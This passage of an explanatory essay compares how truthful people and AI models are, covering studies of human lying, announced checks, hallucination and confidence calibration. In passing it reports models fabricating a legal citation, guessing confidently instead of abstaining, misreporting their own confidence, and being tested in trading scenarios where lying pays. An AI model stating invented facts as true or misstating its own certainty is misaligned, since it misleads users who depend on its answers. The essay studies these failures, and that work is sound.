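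Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig seem to find more dishonesty in *The Truth About Lies*. They combined 565 experiments and estimated the share of participants who lied in four kinds of task.

| Task | Estimated share who lied |
|---|---|
| Reporting a die roll | 52% |
| Sending another player a message about which option pays more | 51% |
| Reporting one's own score on number puzzles | 48% |
| Reporting a coin flip | 30% |

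The two reviews measure different things. Suppose 100 people each flip a coin and get $1 for reporting heads. Fifty get heads and have no reason to lie. If 30% of the other fifty lie, the liars gain $15 in total, out of a possible $50. So 30% of the people who were tempted lied, 15% of all participants lied, and the group gave up 70% of what it could have gained by lying. With dice, the two measures differ even more, because many liars claim less than the maximum.

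The percentages in the table are not very precise. The die-roll figure is an upper bound, because it comes from people who rolled the worst number and had the most to gain by lying. Some wrong scores on the puzzles were probably honest counting errors. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs that journals published some kinds of result more readily than others. About three-fifths of the observations came from students. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the share of liars was 15 percentage points lower in field experiments than in the laboratory.

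### Being seen is enough to matter

People lie less when somebody could find out, even if nothing would happen to them. In one experiment, Abeler and colleagues had a computer make the random draw so they could later see the true result. They kept participants anonymous and punished no one, but these participants still overstated their results significantly less than those whose draws the researchers could not see.

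A lie also seems easier to tell when it is plausible. When Abeler and colleagues raised the share of draws that paid the higher amount from 10% to 60%, the share of people who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points. At 10%, a claim to have won would have looked suspicious. The researchers conclude that most people want both to be honest and to look honest. An announced check can act on the second motive, because being caught in a lie would make a person look dishonest.

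### Telling people about a check

In experiments with a "bogus pipeline", researchers attach participants to an impressive machine and tell them that it can detect lies. The machine does nothing, so any change in the answers comes from the announcement. In 1993, Neal Roese and David Jamieson combined 31 such studies and found that people admitted more readily to attitudes and behaviour they might otherwise have hidden, such as prejudice. This is good evidence that an announced check can make people more honest about themselves, but it doesn't show that a check makes them more accurate about anything else.

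A field experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, published in 2015, comes closer to an announced fact-check. Before the November 2012 election, they sent letters to a random selection of legislators in nine American states, warning of the damage to their reputations and chances of re-election if fact-checkers caught them making questionable claims. These legislators were substantially less likely than the others to receive a negative rating from fact-checkers or have their accuracy questioned in public. But such criticism was rare in every group, and the result does not show whether the letters made legislators more accurate or led them to make fewer checkable claims.

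Reminding people of a moral rule is less reliable. In a 2008 experiment with the number puzzles, students who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not cheat, but a 2018 replication by many laboratories did not find this effect. The coding model in *Truthgate* responded much more strongly to a reminder, but its instruction named the exact behaviour to avoid.

### When the check is too weak

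*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) added a real check to a task much like the die roll. Each of 170 students in Paderborn, Germany, drew a numbered card and reported the number. One winner per session received €15 times the reported number. Unknown to the students, almost all the cards were twos, so the researchers could see who had lied.

The winner's card might be checked, and higher reports were more likely to be checked. A winner who drew a 2 and reported it would receive €30. If they reported a 6 instead, there was a 60% chance of a check, and two-thirds of those checks led to a punishment that cut the prize to €15. They therefore had a 60% chance of €90 and a 40% chance of €15, or €60 on average. Honesty would have paid as much on average only if the chance of punishment had been 80%.

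About half of the students were honest anyway. The table shows how the results varied with who ran the check and whether the students knew its rules.

| Check | Honest | Overstated a little | Claimed a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a person, rules known | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| By a computer, rules known | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| By a person, rules hidden | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| By a computer, rules hidden | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

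The share of honest students did not differ significantly between the groups, but the size of the lies did. When a computer ran the check using rules hidden from the students, 18 of 38 claimed a 6, compared with 4 of 41 when students knew the rules. Students who know the rules can see that a smaller lie is less likely to be punished, while those who don't may see no reason to stop at a small lie.

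Every group in the experiment faced a check, so the results cannot show whether checking made anyone more honest. Protte and Mir Djawadi note that cheating was fairly common compared with similar studies, and suggest that describing the penalties may have drawn attention to the opportunity to cheat. The groups were small, with only 17 to 23 cheaters in each. Students who cheated described themselves as more willing to take risks, so some of the honest students may simply have been cautious.

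### The median person and the biggest liars

The average number of lies can be a poor guide to how a typical person behaves, because a few people tell a large share of them. In a survey published in 2010, Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and Franklin Boster asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but 60% said they had told none, so the median was zero. About 5% of the people told almost half of the lies, or around 16 each. The other 350 people who reported lying told about two or three each on average.

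These figures depend on people reporting their own lies truthfully, which frequent liars may not do. But the Paderborn experiment found a similar, though weaker, pattern in lies that the researchers could observe. The median student did not overstate the card, while the average overstatement was about 1.4. The 37 students who claimed a 6, just over a fifth of the students, accounted for about 63% of all the overstatement.

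A small change in behaviour can also flip the median. The median person is honest if 48% of people lie in a task, but a liar if 52% do. In three of the four tasks that Gerlach and colleagues reviewed, the estimated share of liars is between 48% and 52%, so we can't tell from them whether the median person lies when tempted. In the coin-flip experiments, the estimate is 30%, so the median person tells the truth.

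## Is a model more truthful than the median person under the same conditions?

The best current models probably answer more factual questions correctly than the median person on almost any subject, and state fewer falsehoods when both have to answer. When both can say "I don't know", the median person may state fewer falsehoods about specialist subjects, because they would decline to answer most of the questions. Both conclusions are tentative, because the studies that tested people and models together mostly used older models or very few people.

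### Two claims about models and people

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a company event for developers that the answer depends on how you measure it. He suspected that models make things up less often than people do, but "in more surprising ways". Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) quotes the remark from a report by TechCrunch.

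One objection is that people mostly choose what they talk about. An accountant rarely makes false statements about Byzantine coins, because nobody asks and the accountant would probably decline to answer if asked. A chatbot gets many such questions and answers most of them, so it can produce far more falsehoods than the accountant even if it would be wrong less often per question.

The second half of Amodei's remark also weakens the first. Listeners expect a stranger to be unreliable on case law, and the stranger usually sounds unsure. A chatbot can give an invented case a name, year and page number in the same tone it uses for a real one. Anthropic's own lawyers had to apologise in a lawsuit involving music publishers for a false citation that Claude had produced.

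In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Scott Alexander argues that a model gives false answers for the same reason a student does, because a guess might be rewarded. He recalls guessing on multiple-choice tests at school whenever he didn't know the answer. Embarrassment kept him from ever guessing on short-answer questions, although writing "John Smith" every time carried no penalty and might eventually have earned him a point. He says that a model has no such embarrassment and that its training rewards right guesses without punishing wrong ones, so it guesses every time. *Worth Reading* (2026), a short response on the ipSpace blog, adds that a model that answers "I don't know" is bad for business.

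Some readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that pretraining does punish wrong guesses. The model's loss, the error score that pretraining reduces, is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If nothing in the text reveals a birthday, a model that gives 365 dates equal probability has a loss of 5.9. A model that puts 90% on 3 July and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of about 8.2. Pretraining therefore favours the model with the more accurate uncertainty. The output loses that uncertainty afterwards, when software picks one date and the resulting sentence leaves out the other 364. Alexander's account fits the right-or-wrong rewards of post-training much better.

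His account also predicts that a penalty for wrong answers should stop the guessing, as it would for a sensible student. In most of the tests that stated a penalty, the guessing continued, so it seems to be a habit rather than a strategy.

Alexander's other evidence is that features related to deception become active in a model while it hallucinates, which he takes to mean that the model knows its chance of being right is very small. One reader replied that brain scans can distinguish true from false memories even when the person is equally willing to endorse both. An internal difference between two answers doesn't show that the speaker is aware of it.

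### What would make the test fair?

A comparison needs the same rules on both sides, and there are more of these than most studies control.

| Condition | A fair version | How a test can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | New to both sides | The model's training data included the questions and answers |
| Abstention | Both may leave blanks | The person must pick an option, but the model may refuse |
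| Penalty | Both know the same scoring rule | The person can win money, but the prompt never mentions points |
| Time and tools | Both can search, or neither can | Only one side has a search engine |
| Announced check | Both hear the same warning | The person knows that a researcher will mark the answers, but the model doesn't |
| Grader | One grader marks all the answers without knowing whose they are | A hedged answer counts as a blank for the person and an error for the model |

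The first condition is hard to meet with a published test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) flags 13.8% of the MMLU exam questions as contaminated, meaning models had probably seen them in training. Rewording questions lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7 percentage points. Some of the drop may be because the new wording was harder, but a person who had never seen the exam would have had no memorised answers to rely on in the first place.

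Penalties are hard to match for another reason. An experimenter can give a person and a model the same rule, such as one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one. The person's points can stand for money. Nobody knows how many points in a prompt would affect a model's answers as much as a dollar affects a person's, so the experimenter can't ensure that the same rule gives both an equally strong incentive.

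The test also requires a median human score, which comes from giving the questions to a broad sample of people. Many published "human baselines" come from one volunteer or from a group with far more education than the public.

### How the measure picks the winner

Suppose a model and a median person each face 100 specialist questions and may leave blanks. The model matches Claude Fable 5.2's results on AA-Omniscience, with 79 right and about 12 wrong. The person's results, invented for illustration, are 6 right, 2 wrong and 92 left blank.

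| Measure | Person | Model | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6% | 79% | Model |
| False statements per question | 0.02 | 0.12 | Person |
| Share of the answers given that are wrong | 25% | about 13% | Model |
| Wrong answers as a share of all that were not right | 2% | 57% | Person |
| Net score, losing 1 point per error | 4 | 67 | Model |
| Net score, losing 9 points per error | −12 | −29 | Person |

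Someone arguing that models are more truthful can cite any of three rows, and so can someone arguing the opposite. The median person states fewer falsehoods because they say very little. The model's answers are more likely to be right, which is what matters when deciding whether to believe a particular one.

The lead in the last row means less than it appears to. If neither changes their answers, the person scores higher than the model once the penalty for an error exceeds 7.3 points. At that penalty both scores are negative, so both would do better to leave every question blank.

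Now suppose the rules forbid blanks. The person might get 10 right and 90 wrong, while the model gets 82 right and 18 wrong. Their knowledge hasn't changed, but the person now makes five times as many false statements as the model, where before they made a sixth as many. Anyone who reports that one side "hallucinates less" should say whether both were allowed to decline to answer.

On everyday questions, people have less reason to stay silent, and the measures are more likely to agree. When the penalty for an error equaled the reward for a right answer, the Israeli students in Koriat and Goldsmith's recall test answered about 12% of general-knowledge questions wrong and only 38% right. Fable 5.2 also answered about 12% wrong, but on much harder questions. The tests were different and thirty years apart, but it would be surprising if the students did better than Fable on the questions they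 were given.

Comparisons with experts often report only accuracy, which isn't enough to show whether the model or the expert is more truthful, let alone more honest. They leave out how often each stated a wrong answer as fact. Suppose a model names the right disease in 80 of 100 cases and a doctor does so in 50. The model is the better diagnostician. But if the doctor called 45 of the 50 wrong diagnoses uncertain, while the model presented all 20 of its wrong diagnoses as fact, the doctor made 5 confident false statements and the model made 20.

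### Common misconceptions

The best-known test with a human baseline is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The human participant's answers were truthful 94% of the time. The best model tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful 58% of the time.

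The gap was even wider for answers that were both true and informative, which made up 87% of the person's answers and 21% of GPT-3's. Informativeness matters because "No comment" counts as truthful under the scoring rules, so a program that always gave that reply would score 100% on truthfulness alone. GPT-3 gave informative but false answers 42% of the time, compared with 6% for the person.

But the conditions were very unequal. The baseline was one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, while GPT-3 had no search tool. Lin and colleagues also tested many draft questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right. This filtering produced 437 of the final 817 questions. The median person would surely score well below 94% working from memory on questions chosen because people get them wrong.

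Larger models in the same family were generally less truthful on this test, because they had learned the misconceptions better. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. GPT-3 is obsolete, so the 58% doesn't describe current models. A high score today would be hard to interpret, because the questions and lists of true and false answers have been public since 2021.

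People also did better than models in a newer comparison. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, gave 28 statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini from May 2025. They report error rates of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models. But their results for individual statements imply that the people were wrong only about 24% of the time. The lower rate would widen the people's lead if the models' figure is right, but the mismatch makes it hard to trust either reported rate. The participants also weren't typical of the public, since nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

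### Who knows when they are wrong?

A wrong answer does less harm if the speaker says it is a guess. Several studies have asked people and models to answer the same questions and say how confident they were.

The strongest evidence against Amodei's claim comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. They generated yes-or-no reasoning problems that models were unlikely to have met in training. People recruited online got 66% right and put their chance of being right at 70% on average, an overestimate of 4 points. Five models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, overestimated their chances by 20 to 60 points. GPT-4o was about as accurate as the people, so lack of ability doesn't explain its overconfidence.

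People and models differed most when they were less than certain. When people said they were 100% sure, they were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. For each 10-point fall in stated confidence, accuracy fell by about 5 points for people and 25 for GPT-4o. People chose "50:50" for nearly 35% of their answers and were right on 54% of those.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answer and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but confidence rose more. People's overconfidence at least doubled, and it rose further when they also saw the chatbot's stated confidence.

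Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, found much more mixed results. In one of five studies, 110 Americans and four chatbots answered 22 trivia questions that were hard to look up. For example, of the 522 baseball players who hit at least one home run in the 2024 season, did more or fewer than 75 hit exactly one? (The number was 69.) Each chatbot took the test 100 times. Afterwards, both the people and the chatbots estimated their own scores.

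| | Right answers out of 22 | Own estimate | Average size of the mistake in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 9.7 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 15.1 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 13.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 16.5 | 6.7 |

Tossing a coin would give 11 right answers on average, so the people did barely better than chance. If their scores followed a normal curve, Sonnet's average was higher than about 98% of them. Sonnet also estimated its own performance most accurately and, unlike GPT-4o and Gemini, tended to underestimate it. Sun and colleagues tested no Claude model, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies.

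The human averages also hide large individual errors. Before the test, participants expected to get 11.2 questions right on average, almost exactly what they achieved. But individual predictions were typically off by 3.5 questions, some far too high and others far too low. The 4-point overestimate in Sun and colleagues' study is also a group average, so it may hide similar errors.

GPT-4o was again more overconfident than people on questions whose answers nobody could look up. Cash and colleagues asked 30 questions about an unnamed American university, such as whether the women's basketball team had higher grades than the men's. GPT-4o estimated that it would get 22.7 right and got 16.3, while people estimated 18.0 and got 15.5.

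The difficulty of the questions could explain much of this pattern. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and somewhat underconfident on easy ones, as psychologists have found with people since the 1970s. For example, when models predicted a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34%, but their chance of being right was about 10%.

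A test that is hard for people and easy for models will make people look overconfident, and a test that is easy for people and hard for models will make models look overconfident. The fairest comparisons are therefore between people and models with similar accuracy, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o. Reasoning ability also seems to improve calibration. Across all the age questions, the five reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested had confidence that about matched their accuracy, while the six ordinary chat models overestimated themselves by about 14 points.

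Only one of these comparisons, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), includes models released in 2026. It scored 15 models and one human volunteer on 200 multiple-choice questions. These included spatial puzzles, calculations, single words from well-known books, and details only an eyewitness could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. Answering at random with a stated confidence of 25% gives 0.1875.

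Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.103, effectively tying with the volunteer, who scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than they would have by answering at random and reporting their confidence honestly. The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question, and one person's score doesn't establish the median person's. ffrench-Constant and colleagues give the volunteer's overall accuracy as 70.5%, but their figures for the four equally sized categories average 66%.

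Later tests without a human group suggest that a model's ability to recognize its errors depends heavily on the task. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), stated confidence separated right from wrong answers very well on 99 trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.96 for a DeepSeek model and 0.94 for a Claude Sonnet model. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

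Stated confidence also depends on how the researcher asks. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that adding details such as age or gender to the prompt lowered stated confidence even when accuracy stayed the same. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of four options in turn, only one of which could be right. The four ratings added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method, when the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, and to between 135% and 243% when it presented each as the user's.

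### Penalties, checks and self-reports

People seem to respond to penalties more than most models do. A larger penalty roughly halved the Israeli students' wrong answers but barely changed GPT-5 mini's error rate. However, four leading models from late 2025 abstained more as the penalty rose. A model that responds poorly to a penalty can still score higher than a person, because it can answer far more questions correctly.

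The effects of announced checks on people and models are harder to compare. The experiments on American legislators and on a coding model have almost nothing in common, and neither shows that a warning made factual claims more accurate.

A filtering check helps the model more, because the model's main disadvantage is that it states more falsehoods. If someone looks up every answer to the 100 specialist questions, catches 90% of the wrong ones and rejects no right ones, the model is left with 79 right answers and about 1.2 wrong ones, and the person with 6 right and 0.2 wrong. The person still has fewer wrong answers, but only by about one per 100 questions, while the model supplies about thirteen times as many right ones. This holds only if the check catches the model's mistakes as well as it catches the person's. A reader who relies on hesitation or clumsy wording to spot mistakes will probably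 catch more of the person's mistakes than the model's.

People and models are both unreliable when they explain their own answers, as the swapped photographs and Claude 3.5 Haiku's sum showed. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models' claims of knowledge much as the over-claiming test does people's, by asking about terms that don't exist. It counts a reply as abstaining if the model says it doesn't know the term or treats it as a misspelling of something else. But people in over-claiming tests only rate how familiar a term seems, so the two error rates can't be compared directly. A fair test would ask people and models to explain the same invented terms.

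| Condition | Who does better | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked, and both must answer | The best models | Moderate: models from early 2025 already beat most people on trivia, but people did better in some studies |
| Unchecked, and both may abstain | Models give more true answers, and people may give fewer false ones on specialist subjects | Weak: it rests on separate tests and illustrative numbers |
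| Unchecked, with something to gain by lying | Unknown | None: people rolled dice for money, while models acted out trading scenarios |
| Wrong answers penalised | People adjust more, but leading models may still score higher | Moderate on adjusting, weak on the final score |
| Announced check | Unknown for facts | Very weak: separate experiments on different behaviour |
| Filtered output | Models, if the check works equally well on both | Arithmetic, with no matched experiment |
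| Self-report of confidence | It depends on the model and the questions | Moderate but mixed, and mostly from older models |
| Self-report of reasons | Neither is reliable | Good evidence of errors on each side, but no matched test |
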